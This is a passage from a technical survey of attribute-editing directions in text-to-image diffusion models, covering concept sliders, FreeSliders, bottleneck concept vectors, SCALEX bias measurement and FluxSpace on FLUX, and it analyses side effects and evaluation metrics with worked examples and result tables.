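Since the frozen model can already compute the slider's target, one could use the target directly during generation. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, do this. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they run the first 15 of 50 steps with a neutral prompt. At each remaining step they make predictions for the neutral, positive and negative prompts and combine them:

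$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neutral}}+\gamma\,(\epsilon_+-\epsilon_-).$$

The 2023 composition baseline was similar to FreeSliders, but it added the positive prompt without subtracting its opposite. In FreeSliders, only the pair of prompts stays fixed, so the method has no direction in the sense of a fixed change to the model.

Generation took 9.5 seconds with the training-free method and 6.5 seconds with a trained slider, but training the slider took 22 minutes. The time saved makes up for the training time after about 440 uses, so a trained slider suits someone who uses a few attributes often, while the training-free method is better for trying many.

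Ezra and colleagues also criticise the CLIP score change as a measure of sliders. It can be high when a picture jumps to its final state at the first setting and then stays the same, which makes for a useless slider. They propose three measures instead:

- Range compares the two ends of the slider. If $a(x,c)$ is the CLIP score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ are the images at the highest and lowest multipliers, it is
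$$\tfrac12\big[a(x_{\max},c_+)-a(x_{\min},c_+)+a(x_{\min},c_-)-a(x_{\max},c_-)\big].$$
- Smoothness is the standard deviation of the jumps in CLIP score between neighbouring settings, after rescaling. Lower is better.
- Preservation is the average LPIPS distance from the unedited image. Lower is better here too.

The benchmark covers ten attributes, with 100 starting noises for each and seven settings per slider. Prompt Sliders learn a new text embedding for each concept, while the text-embedding baseline uses the difference between the embeddings of the two opposite prompts.

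| Method | Range | Smoothness | Preservation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.283 | 0.018 | 3.56 |
| Trained concept sliders | 2.54 | 0.276 | 0.062 | 3.11 |
| Text-embedding difference | 0.93 | 0.285 | 0.019 | 1.62 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.57 | 0.257 | 0.125 | 1.24 |
| Prompt Sliders | 0.08 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.78 |

Trained sliders come second overall, well ahead of the other methods. Their range is only 0.31 smaller than that of FreeSliders, which is less than half the spread that Ezra and colleagues report for either method. The difference in preservation is clearer, as trained sliders changed the picture more than three times as much as FreeSliders did.

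That difference in preservation barely affects the overall score, which divides range by one plus the preservation value and then adds one minus the smoothness value. If trained sliders had preserved pictures as well as FreeSliders, their score would have risen by only about 0.1. The ranking therefore mostly reflects range, which still depends on CLIP. The methods differ little in smoothness, and Prompt-to-Prompt scores best on it even though it left some attributes practically unchanged.

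The choice of multipliers mattered about as much as the choice of method. With the usual multipliers from −3 to 3, trained sliders scored 2.26 and FreeSliders 3.04. Ezra and colleagues then searched for the point where each attribute stops changing usefully, and spaced the multipliers so that CLIP scores rose more evenly. This raised the trained sliders' score to 3.11, slightly above that of the untuned FreeSliders. The search needs 390 test images and 31 minutes per attribute, which is longer than training a slider. It can also fail, as it did for lipstick, where it reduced the trained slider's range from 1.22 to 0.11.

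The averages hide large differences between attributes. At the usual settings, the trained slider had a wider range than FreeSliders for a cluttered room (2.01 against 1.14), but FreeSliders had the wider range for lipstick (2.42 against 1.22). Both had a narrow range for surprise (0.23 and 0.46).

### When words fail to define the attribute

Both methods depend on how the model responds to two opposite prompts, and it responds poorly for some attributes. Chen and colleagues tested lighting direction on SDXL with 553 prompts and five settings per slider. They measured lighting direction as the brightness of the right half of the picture minus that of the left. The table gives the effect as a share of the natural variation in lighting. Selectivity is the effect divided by the largest unwanted change among five other measurements. The last column gives the share of cases where the lighting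 moved steadily in the requested direction.

| Method | Effect | Selectivity | Steady change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sliders | 0.039 | 0.45 | 33.5% |
| FreeSliders | 0.026 | 0.50 | 26.2% |
| Measured Sliders | 0.153 | 1.76 | 98.9% |

The text-based sliders hardly changed the lighting, and something else always changed more on average. Even 33.5% is low, because a slider that shifted the light steadily, but left or right at random, would reach 50%.

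Measured Sliders are also LoRAs, so low-rank weights can represent the attribute. They differ in training, which rewards a change in the measured lighting and penalises changes in the other measurements. The comparison favours them because Chen and colleagues trained and graded their sliders with nearly the same formulas. Few attributes are as easy to compute as brightness, and there is no such formula for age or rust.

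Both approaches remain in use. *FlowSlider* (2026) needs no training and gets its sliders from editors based on rectified flow, a relative of diffusion. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a LoRA that turns lights on or off depending on the sign of its scale. *SliderEdit++* (2026) still lists smoothness, consistency and independence between controls as weaknesses of existing sliders.

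### Many sliders from one prompt

The methods above all require someone to choose the attribute first. *SliderSpace* (ICCV 2025) needs only a prompt such as "picture of a monster". It generates about 5,000 images, runs PCA on their CLIP embeddings, and trains one LoRA for each component $v_i$ by minimising $1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,v_i)$, where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change the slider causes in the CLIP embedding. Finding 64 sliders took under two hours on one graphics card, and rank-one LoRAs worked better than higher-rank ones for the same amount of training. In a user study, people judged images made with three random sliders more diverse than the base model's in 72.4% of comparisons. For artistic styles, 10 of these sliders matched the coverage of 64 hand-specified concept sliders, as measured by FID against pictures made with 4,388 artists' names. But the sliders are perpendicular only in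 CLIP's embedding space, and PCA can still combine two attributes that usually occur together. The labels, which a language model wrote, can also be inaccurate. One slider for "scientist" was labelled "Black Lab Technician", although the pictures didn't distinguish a technician from a scientist.

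## Repeating the findings in large text-to-image models and diffusion transformers

The clearest h-space results come from models trained on one kind of image, usually celebrity portraits. In Stable Diffusion, Jeong and colleagues' transplants had weaker effects, and Schaerf and colleagues' swaps of bottleneck activations hardly changed the image. The bottleneck also has a different role in Stable Diffusion. The table compares the bottleneck's size with the size of the U-Net's input. The bottleneck shapes for the two Stable Diffusion models come from *SCALEX*.

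| Model | Numbers entering the U-Net | Numbers at the bottleneck | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA portraits | 3×256×256 = 196,608 | 512×8×8 = 32,768 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4×64×64 = 16,384 | 1,280×8×8 = 81,920 | 5 |
| SDXL | 4×128×128 = 65,536 | 1,280×32×32 = 1,310,720 | 20 |

The portrait model's bottleneck is too small to hold a copy of the image. Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has fewer positions than the input but more numbers in total, so it has room for more than a summary.

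### Concept vectors trained in Stable Diffusion

A method presented at the CVPR conference in 2024 nevertheless found offsets that work. Its developers call them concept vectors. To learn "female", the method does the following:

1. Generate pictures with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "a female person".
2. Pair each picture with the prompt "a person", which leaves out the attribute.
3. Add noise $\epsilon$ at a random timestep, and let the frozen model predict it with a vector $c$ added to the bottleneck activations.
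4. Adjust only $c$, to reduce $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\text{“a person”},c)\|^2$.

Every picture shows a woman but the prompt doesn't mention it, so $c$ can lower the error by supplying that information. About 200 pictures are enough to learn $c$. The same 81,920 numbers apply to every image and timestep, so $c$ is more constrained than Haas and colleagues' mean difference, which has separate activations for each timestep.

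The main test used 36 professions and 5,400 images. The developers added vectors for gender or race and measured how far the resulting images were from an even split between groups, using a deviation ratio that runs from 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone belongs to one group). UCE is an alternative method that corrects the model's bias word by word.

| Test | Stable Diffusion | UCE | Concept vectors |
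|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

This is good evidence that a fixed offset can control gender in a large model, and one extra word in the prompt doesn't undo it. But the averages don't show how much the effect varies between professions, and the offset can't fully overcome the model's association when it is strong enough. With the gender vectors, doctors came out at 0.00, while construction workers only fell from 1.00 to 0.80 and hairdressers from 0.92 to 0.72. A ratio of 0.80 still means that nine in ten people are of the same gender.

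Subtracting a vector works less well than training one for the opposite effect. On 931 prompts that tend to produce sexual images, subtracting a vector for sexual content lowered the score for such content from 0.37 to 0.30. A vector trained on images made with "sexual" as a negative prompt lowered it to 0.22. The developers suggest that a negative multiplier puts the model in conditions that training didn't cover.

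The vectors also change things they shouldn't. Those learned from CelebA photographs picked up the dataset's centred faces along with the smile or the glasses. To keep the result closer to the original picture, the developers average the edited and unedited noisy images at each step.

Swapping the bottleneck does almost nothing, yet a trained vector works, possibly because a swap inserts only activations that another picture produced, while training can give the vector any length and direction. The developers did find that long vectors pull the picture away from its prompt. These results therefore show that the bottleneck *can* control gender in Stable Diffusion, but not that it normally does.

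### Reading directions from prompts

*Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) skips the training and records the bottleneck's activations when the model processes a prompt. *SCALEX* (November 2025) extends this method to SDXL and to more prompt wordings.

The recorded activations depend on the timestep and the starting noise as well as the prompt. The method doesn't average over timesteps. It adds a ready-made LoRA that turns Stable Diffusion into a latent consistency model, which estimates the finished image in one step, and records the bottleneck only at that first step. For the noise, it does average. It compares two prompts $p_1$ and $p_2$ under the same random seed $s$, then takes the mean difference over $N$ seeds:

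$$\bar d=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\big[h(p_1,s)-h(p_2,s)\big].$$

Averaging over seeds removes whatever varies between them, but if the model gives every woman long hair, long hair stays in the direction for "woman". *SCALEX* treats attributes that always appear in this way as associations the model has learned. That makes sense in a study of bias, but it means the method cannot separate one attribute from another that always comes with it.

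To measure gender bias, the method compares the activations for a neutral prompt, $h_0$, with those for female and male versions:

$$\Delta=d(h_f,h_0)-d(h_m,h_0),$$

where $d$ is cosine distance. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model's default doctor, say, is closer to "a male doctor". As a check, CLIP classified the people in images made from the neutral prompts. Here are five of the ten professions:

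| Profession | Women, SD 1.5 | $\Delta$, SD 1.5 | Women, SDXL | $\Delta$, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.3% | −0.0003 | 60.0% | 0.0107 |
| Chef | 11.7% | 0.0138 | 3.3% | 0.0185 |
| Doctor | 45.0% | 0.0170 | 23.3% | 0.0371 |
| Engineer | 1.7% | 0.0394 | 6.7% | 0.0428 |
| Pilot | 1.7% | 0.0470 | 0.0% | 0.0917 |

Across all ten professions, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the share of women is −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. The bottleneck clearly carries information about who will appear, but $\Delta$ only roughly predicts the share of women in individual professions. Doctors have a higher $\Delta$ than chefs in both models, but a far larger share of the doctors are women. The percentages are consistent with 60 images per profession, so a single image accounts for 1.7%.

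The results also depend on the wording. The original test used "female" and "male". Replacing them with "Ms." and "Mr." gave results that correlated with the originals at 0.72 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 0.50 in SDXL. First names gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.62, but a name also suggests an age and a culture, so it adds other attributes to the comparison.

The same recordings can also reveal associations that researchers didn't think to test. Portrait captions about bald heads and beards were closer to "man", and those about long, softly curled hair were closer to "woman". Zeng and colleagues also ran 24,700 food captions through the model and grouped the activations. The captions in one group had only square plates in common, and another group contained rectangular plates. Adding the square-plate group's average to "a photo of food" produced an image of food on a square plate. Adding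 the averages for square plates and pots produced a square pot.

Some of these directions can be used to edit pictures as well as describe them, but the evidence is a few examples, mostly from the version of the model with the consistency LoRA. *SCALEX* has one figure showing a male-to-female direction working in ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Artists' styles at the bottleneck

Style is a harder test for h-space. In Jeong and colleagues' mixed portraits, the rest of the network mostly determined the colours. Lee, Kim and colleagues reported in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (August 2026) that bottleneck offsets could reproduce a painter's general style.

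As in Asyrp, they train a small network to compute the offset, but their training is closer to that of the concept vectors. They pair 500 to 1,800 works by one artist with the same prompt, "A painting", and train the network so that the offset improves the noise prediction. The fixed prompt is meant to keep the artist's name from pulling everything towards a few famous pictures. A separate CLIP-based guidance step preserves the content of the photograph.

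The table shows the results for Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CFSD measures how much the structure of the photograph changed, and diversity measures how much the generated pictures differ from one another in CLIP's embedding.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CFSD (lower is better) | Diversity | 1 − precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the artist's name | 11.97 | 0.743 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
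| Textual Inversion | 7.67 | 0.167 | 0.220 | 0.550 |
| Custom Diffusion | 9.49 | 0.121 | 0.289 | 0.933 |
| Bottleneck offset | 9.46 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.988 |

The offset beats a plain prompt on every measure except perhaps the last, and its diversity is the closest to that of the real paintings (0.335), but it preserves structure worse than either trained alternative. Lee and colleagues read the last column as proof that their method avoids memorising paintings. But a value of 0.988 also means that only about 1% of the pictures fall within the range of real Van Goghs, which could reflect either originality or a failure to look like Van Gogh.

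Their most useful result is a failure to separate an artist's style from his subject matter. Nicholas Roerich painted mostly mountains, and the offset learned from his paintings turned a field with trees into mountain shapes. Nothing in the training separates the two, because anything that helps the model predict Roerich's pictures lowers the error. The centred faces in the CelebA concept vectors probably have the same cause.

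The method also worked in example images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Each model needed its own trained network because the models' bottlenecks differ in size.

### What replaces the bottleneck in a transformer

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX use a transformer instead of a U-Net. The transformer divides the compressed image into tokens and passes them through a stack of blocks of constant size, so no layer is an obvious counterpart to h-space. In the comparison of architectures mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues found no units for pose or composition in a transformer's middle block.

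The text works differently as well. A U-Net reads the text embedding but never changes it. SD3 and FLUX join the two lists of tokens and let every token attend to every other. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, split the resulting attention scores into four blocks, with $i$ for image and $t$ for text:

$$\begin{bmatrix}q_i\\ q_t\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}k_i^{\top}&k_t^{\top}\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}q_ik_i^{\top}&q_ik_t^{\top}\\ q_tk_i^{\top}&q_tk_t^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

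The medium version of SD3 has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens. The image-to-image block of the attention matrix, $q_ik_i^{\top}$, captures the layout, much as self-attention does in a U-Net. The block $q_ik_t^{\top}$ shows where in the image each word applies. In the text-to-text block, most tokens attend mainly to themselves. The remaining block, $q_tk_i^{\top}$, has no counterpart in a U-Net, because it lets the image change the representation of the words.

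When editing, an offset added to the vector for "woman" stays the same throughout generation in a U-Net, but in SD3 the first block mixes it with information from the picture. By the tenth block, the offset may differ from one picture to the next.

Shin and colleagues keep the original image's layout by replacing the new picture's image queries and keys with those of the original during the first 20% of the steps, instead of adding a direction. They don't replace the text tokens' queries and keys; when they did, small differences between the prompts caused unwanted changes to the image.

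These models also have a different training target. SD3 and FLUX use rectified flow, in which the noisy image is a straight mixture,

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,$$

with $t$ running from 1 to 0. The network predicts the velocity, $v=\epsilon-x_0$, and each step moves the image a short way against it. As with DDIM, a constant shift therefore adds up to much the same total however many steps the sampler takes.

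### FluxSpace

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, look for directions in the outputs of FLUX's attention layers. They use only the 19 of the model's 57 blocks that keep separate weights for text and image. To add eyeglasses, they run the attention layer in each of these blocks with three text conditions: the original prompt $c$, the edit prompt $c_e$ ("eyeglasses") and an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The corresponding outputs are $l_c$, $l_e$ and $l_\varnothing$.

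The output $l_e$ contains features of the present image as well as eyeglasses. To remove what belongs to the image, the method subtracts the projection of $l_e$ onto $l_\varnothing$:

$$l_e'=l_e-\frac{l_e\cdot l_\varnothing}{\|l_\varnothing\|^2}\,l_\varnothing .$$

If $l_\varnothing=(4,0)$ and $l_e=(5,2)$, for example, the projection is $(5,0)$ and $l_e'=(0,2)$. Plain subtraction of $l_\varnothing$ would have left $(1,2)$, which still has a part along the image features. The layer then passes on

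$$\hat l=l_c+\lambda_{\text{fine}}\,l_e' .$$

A mask limits the edit to relevant parts of the picture. It comes from the attention between each image position and the first token of the edit prompt, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Dalva and colleagues pass each scaled value $m$ through the function $\sigma(10(m-0.5))$ and keep the positions where the result is at least 0.5. The function equals 0.5 at $m=0.5$, so at the default setting, applying the 0.5 cut-off directly to $m$ would give the same mask.

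For changes of style, the method also edits the pooled text embedding, a single CLIP vector that summarises the prompt. It removes from the edit's vector the part that lies along the original's, and mixes the remainder $c_e'$ with the original:

$$\hat c_{\text{pool}}=(1-\lambda_{\text{coarse}})\,c_{\text{pool}}+\lambda_{\text{coarse}}\,c_e' .$$

FLUX normally uses this vector to scale and shift the features before attention. The edited vector acts only on the text features, while the image features keep the original vector.

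The test covered two edits on 60 images. Each cell gives how well the edited image matches the edit's text, as measured by CLIP, then how similar it is to the original, as measured by DINO, a vision network trained without labels. Higher is better for both. Fifty people also rated the edits from 1 to 5.

| Method | Model | Eyeglasses | Smile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | SDXL | 0.372 / 0.918 | 0.363 / 0.911 | 3.04 |
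| TurboEdit | SDXL Turbo | 0.363 / 0.895 | 0.369 / 0.908 | 2.75 |
| Concept sliders | FLUX | 0.288 / 0.786 | 0.362 / 0.868 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | FLUX | 0.305 / 0.936 | 0.344 / 0.913 | 2.91 |
| FluxSpace | FLUX | 0.318 / 0.940 | 0.350 / 0.935 | 4.19 |

FluxSpace preserves the picture best but ranks third and fourth on the match with the text, so part of its advantage may come from making fainter edits. The comparison with RF-Inversion is more convincing, because FluxSpace does better on both measures for both edits and runs on the same model. The ratings also clearly favour FluxSpace, but raters judged whether the picture showed the attribute while preserving the person, so their answers can't separate the two.

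Dalva and colleagues' experiments don't establish that the attention outputs form a linear space or that attributes are highly disentangled in it, though they describe it that way. They recompute $l_e'$ for every image, step and layer, which makes it closer to classifier-free guidance than to a fixed direction. They didn't test whether an average of $l_e'$ over several faces would work on other faces, as Kwon and colleagues' smile offset did. The multiplier also needed a different value for each edit, 5 for eyeglasses and 8 for a smile.

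### A lighting adapter from 320 pairs

Fixed changes to the weights also work in transformers, at least for narrow tasks. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, from October 2026, trains a LoRA that switches on lamps in photographs of rooms. FLUX.1 Kontext is a version of FLUX that edits a given picture. The training set has only about 320 pairs of pictures, about 90% of them synthetic, and each pair shows the same room with a lamp on and off.

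During training, the model predicts the velocity twice for the same noisy picture, once with the LoRA at strength $+s$ and once at $-s$. The direction is half the difference, per unit of strength:

$$\Delta=\frac{v(+s)-v(-s)}{2s}.$$

Everything the two predictions share cancels, including the base model's behaviour and any effect proportional to $s^2$, such as the quadratic term that makes strong concept sliders behave unevenly. The method computes $\Delta_A$ for turning the lamp on and $\Delta_B$ for turning it off, and penalises $\|\Delta_A+\Delta_B\|^2$ to make the two opposite.

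This penalty would push the effect of a LoRA that simply added light, whatever the input, towards zero, because such a LoRA would have $\Delta_A=\Delta_B$. The training therefore favours an adapter whose effect depends on the task, which is not what one wants from a fixed direction. A negative multiplier doesn't switch the lamp off either. That needs a separately trained LoRA, partly because a bright lamp hides details that the model then has to invent.

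The adapter scored 0.608 for switching lamps on, against 0.591 for LightLab, the best of the four other systems. The lead is too small to mean much, since the underlying averages are consistent with a test on 13 pictures for the adapter and 10 for LightLab, and a language model did much of the grading. The language model gave the adapter 1.92 out of 2 for switching the right lamp on, but only 1.69 out of 5 for preserving the scene, though no other system did better on preservation. The adapter was less reliable on lamps missing from the training data, such as chandeliers with candle-shaped bulbs. There is no trial without the penalty on $\Delta_A+\Delta_B$, so the small dataset may be enough mainly because FLUX.1 Kontext already edits pictures well.

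### Scale or architecture?

It is tempting to say that directions get harder to find as models grow, but the models differ in much more than size. Shin and colleagues list the main differences:

| Models | Parameters | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 to SDXL | 0.86 to 2.6 billion | A second text encoder; also larger pictures and a larger bottleneck |
| SDXL to SD3 Medium | 2.6 to 2 billion | Transformer instead of U-Net, a third text encoder (T5), rectified flow |
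| SD3 Medium to SD3.5 Large | 2 to 8 billion | 24 blocks become 38 |
| SDXL to FLUX.1-dev | 2.6 to 11.9 billion | Transformer, T5 in place of one CLIP encoder, rectified flow |

The best evidence about the effect of scale comes from the SD3 family, whose models share nearly the same design. Shin and colleagues found that attention maps were noisier in the larger models, although the maps still covered the right regions. To get usable masks from these models, they had to pick the five best blocks and smooth the result. A method like FluxSpace, which takes its mask from attention, may therefore need more care in a larger model.

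*SCALEX* reports stronger gender bias in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images support this, as the average share of women across the ten professions fell from 22% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 15% in SDXL. The larger values of $\Delta$ are weaker evidence, because cosine distances in two spaces of such different sizes aren't directly comparable. Neither result shows that scale caused the difference, because the text encoders also changed.

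SDXL and SD3 Medium are the closest in size for comparing architectures. SD3's attention located the relevant part of the image more precisely, so changing "blue daylight" to "red dawn" affected only that part, whereas SDXL changed the whole image. But Shin and colleagues also found that attention maps from the T5 encoder were usually sharper than those from CLIP, and SDXL has no T5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the text encoder. FluxSpace's comparison with LEDITS++ is even harder to attribute to architecture, because the editing method, text encoder and model size change as well.

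Training concept vectors could help separate some of these causes, because the method requires only a place to add a vector. Someone could train a "female" vector at the bottleneck of SDXL and at each block of SD3 Medium and SD3.5 Large. If the vector worked in SD3 Medium but not in SD3.5 Large, that would suggest scale was the cause. If it worked in SDXL but in no block of either transformer, scale would be an unlikely explanation, though the difference could still come from the text encoder or the training target.

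## Measurements of side effects: when one edit changes other attributes

Most tests of editing directions check whether the intended attribute changed and how much of the picture changed with it. Haas and colleagues also measured which other attributes changed. They applied directions for five facial attributes to 100 samples, used CLIP to score how each edit affected all five, and repeated the test ten times. They had found these directions from examples picked by an attribute classifier, so the CLIP scores are a more independent check than they are for Asyrp, which uses CLIP to find its directions.

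Only two of the five directions changed their intended attribute more than they changed the other four. By this measure, the glasses direction mainly changed age, moving it by 0.68 and glasses by 0.32.

### Removing one direction from another

Haas and colleagues correct a direction $v_1$ by subtracting the part of it that lies along an unwanted direction $v_2$:

$$v_1'=v_1-\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2 .$$

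Suppose h-space had only two dimensions, with a glasses direction of (4, 3) and an age direction of (1, 2). Their inner product is 10 and the squared length of the age direction is 5, so the projection of the glasses direction onto the age direction is (10/5)×(1, 2) = (2, 4). Subtracting this from the glasses direction leaves (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the age direction.

To remove several directions from $v_1$, one puts them in the columns of a matrix $V$ and subtracts $V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}v_1$ from $v_1$. Subtracting them one after another can fail when the unwanted directions aren't orthogonal, because removing the second can bring back some of the first.

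After the correction, each of the five edits changed its intended attribute more than any other. But the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, which is larger than the uncorrected edit's effect on glasses.

The explanation depends on which directions Haas and colleagues removed, which they don't report for the table. Their example pictures show an age edit with gender removed and a glasses edit with age removed. If they removed only age from the glasses direction, the correction did nothing to limit its effect on hats. If they also removed the hat direction, the corrected edit still changed hats despite being perpendicular to that direction.

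That second case is possible because a mean-difference direction for age shows where older faces lie in h-space, not which changes make a face look older. In the same example, suppose that a face's age score rises by 1 for each unit moved along either axis, while its hat score rises by 1 along the first axis and falls by 1 along the second. A small edit $v$ then changes each score by $g\cdot v$, with $g=(1,1)$ for age and $g=(1,-1)$ for hats.

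| Glasses direction | Change in age score | Change in hat score |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction, (4, 3) | 7 | 1 |
| After correction, (2, −1) | 1 | 3 |

The corrected direction still ages the face a little, and its effect on hats has tripled. It is also shorter than the original, and raising the multiplier to restore the length would bring the change in age to 2.2 and the change in hats to 6.7.

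The direction (1, 2) can differ from the response (1, 1) even in a simple linear model. If the activations are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$ and the score depends on them linearly, the average difference between high and low scorers is proportional to $\Sigma g$. In the example, it's enough that the activations have twice as much variance along the second axis as along the first. Removing the component along $g$ instead gives (0.5, −0.5), which leaves age unchanged and changes the hat score by 1. In a real U-Net, $g$ differs between images and timesteps, so this correction would no longer give a single fixed direction.

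### Preservation prompts in concept sliders

Gandikota and colleagues deal with side effects during training. Their full method adds up the slider's basic difference, between the noise predictions for "old person" and "young person", over a set $\mathcal P$ of attributes to preserve, such as races:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_t)+\eta\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,(c_+,p))-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,(c_-,p))\big].$$

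Each pair of prompts now names the same race on both sides, for example "old Asian person" and "young Asian person".

A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose the model draws men for 80% of old people and 50% of young people. At a very noisy timestep, the prediction for "old person" is roughly an average over men and women in those proportions. Write $m$ and $f$ for the predictions for a young man and a young woman, and $a$ for the change that ageing makes to either. The basic difference is

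$$\big[0.8(m+a)+0.2(f+a)\big]-\big[0.5m+0.5f\big]=a+0.3\,(m-f),$$

so the slider learns to make people older and also more male. With one pair of prompts for men and one for women, the sum is $a+a=2a$, and the shift towards men disappears.

The factor of 2 arises because the formula adds the differences instead of averaging them, so using more preservation prompts strengthens the edit at the same $\eta$. This may explain why the full method changed the CLIP score more than the version without these prompts, even though one might expect the prompts to weaken the edit.

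The next table sets the age slider's interference figures beside those of two rival methods, all measured on 2,500 images.

| Method | Share of images with changed race or gender |
|---|---|
| Slider, full method | 0.10 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.33 |
| Slider without preservation prompts | 0.36 |
| Composition of prompts | 0.38 |

Without preservation prompts, the slider is hardly better than combining the noise predictions of two prompts. A LoRA alone therefore doesn't isolate an attribute, although the low-rank limit clearly helps. Prompt-to-Prompt has the worst side effects relative to the size of its edit. It changed race or gender in a third of the images, even though its ageing effect, measured by CLIP score, was less than a third of the slider's.

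Gandikota and colleagues don't explain how they judged whether race or gender had changed, which matters most for the lowest figure, 0.10. If a classifier made errors on 5% of pictures, independently before and after the edit, it would report a change of gender in about 9.5% of pairs even if the edit never changed anyone's gender. Errors on two similar pictures probably coincide more often than independent errors would, which would lower that rate, but some of the 0.10 could still come from errors in judging the pictures.

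The larger limitation is that someone must list in advance which attributes to preserve. The prompts don't directly protect attributes that nobody thought of or that are hard to put into words, such as the shape of a jaw. Even listed attributes can change. If races and genders are listed separately, the pair "old Asian person" and "young Asian person" fixes race but still lets the proportion of men differ. Fixing both requires a pair for every combination, so five races and two genders need ten pairs, and adding three age-neutral hairstyles would raise that to 30. Gandikota and colleagues say that choosing the attributes to preserve needs more care and would preferably be automatic.

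### Correlations in the examples and in the model

Haas and colleagues suggest that the glasses direction also changes age because glasses and age are correlated in the training photographs. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the correlation. If, for example, 60% of the faces with glasses are old and 30% of those without are, subtracting the average for faces without glasses from the average for faces with them gives the change for glasses plus 0.3 times the change for age.

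One could test the explanation by choosing the same number of old faces for both groups, so that the age term cancels. Any ageing that remained would have to come from something else, such as how the U-Net responds to the edit or how CLIP scores it.

Anand and colleagues criticise methods based on sampled images because the directions depend on which images were sampled. Their method derives directions from the attention weights, so it needs no sample. But the model learned those weights from photographs, and correlations in the photographs can affect the weights too.

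*NoiseCLR* (2024) includes a test similar to that of Haas and colleagues, using pictures of cars made with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. For each edit, the table gives the change in CLIP's probability for the intended attribute, then the largest rise and the largest fall among the other four attributes, all in percentage points.

| Edit | Intended attribute | Largest rise elsewhere | Largest fall elsewhere |
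|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | +8.3 | Wagon, +5.1 | Muscle car, −18.4 |
| Pickup | +22.9 | Wagon, +39 | Sports car, −36.3 |
| Sports car | +31.8 | Pickup, +11.1 | Wagon, −18 |
| Muscle car | +33.9 | Sports car, +19.7 | Nature, −2.1 |
| Wagon | +43.1 | None | Sports car, −34.1 |

The edit meant to produce a pickup raised the wagon score more than the pickup score. Some of the other changes are expected because car types largely exclude one another. A car that becomes a pickup, for example, should look less like a sports car. The nature edit is a better test of side effects because it is supposed to change only the background. It lowered the muscle-car score by more than twice as much as it raised the nature score.

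The published table has a row for each edit and a column for each attribute, but these may be swapped. According to the text, the sports-car edit lowers the pickup score, but in the table the score rises by 11.1. The text's description fits only if the rows and columns are swapped, while its comments on the nature edit fit the table as labelled. With the swap, each edit would raise its own attribute most, but the wagon edit would still raise the pickup score by 39 points, nearly as much as the wagon score.

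The developers blame biases in Stable Diffusion, but again did not measure those biases. Another of their experiments suggests that the search for directions also affects entanglement. With the same model, training only 10 directions for faces instead of 100 produced slightly more entangled edits. They suspect that having to keep 100 directions distinct forces each to be more specific. They also apply most edits only from timestep $0.5T$ onwards because earlier edits disturb more of the picture, though the eyeglasses edit needs to start between $0.9T$ and $0.8T$.

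### Curvature and isometric training

A direction can also have side effects because the space is curved. For a small multiplier $\gamma$, the change in an unintended attribute's score $s$ is approximately

$$\Delta s\approx\gamma\,g\cdot v+\tfrac12\gamma^2\,v^{\top}Hv,$$

where $g$ is the response at the starting point and $H$ describes how the response changes as one moves away from it. A perfect correction would make the first term zero, but the second would remain and would grow with the square of the strength.

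Applying the edit with both signs separates the two terms. If an edit changes the age score by +5 at $\gamma=1$ and by −3 at $\gamma=-1$, the linear part is half the difference, 4, and the curved part is half the sum, 1. Correlated examples mainly produce the linear part. None of the tests above makes this comparison.

In *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024) attribute abrupt changes along paths in the starting noise to geometry. Nearly all starting noises have about the same length, so they lie near the surface of a sphere. A straight line between two of them passes through the interior, which the model was not trained on. Spherical interpolation stays on the surface, but in one example a path between images of two men still passed through an image of a woman. Hahm and colleagues take such jumps as a sign of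 entanglement.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the map from the noisy image to the bottleneck comes closer to a scaled isometry, meaning a map that preserves angles and multiplies all distances by the same number. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of this map in coordinates on the sphere, and $G$ the matrix that gives true distances in those coordinates. A scaled isometry has $R=J^{\top}JG^{-1}=cI$ for some constant $c$. The training loss adds a small multiple of

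$$L_{\text{iso}}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Tr}(R^2)\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Tr}(R)\big]^2}.$$

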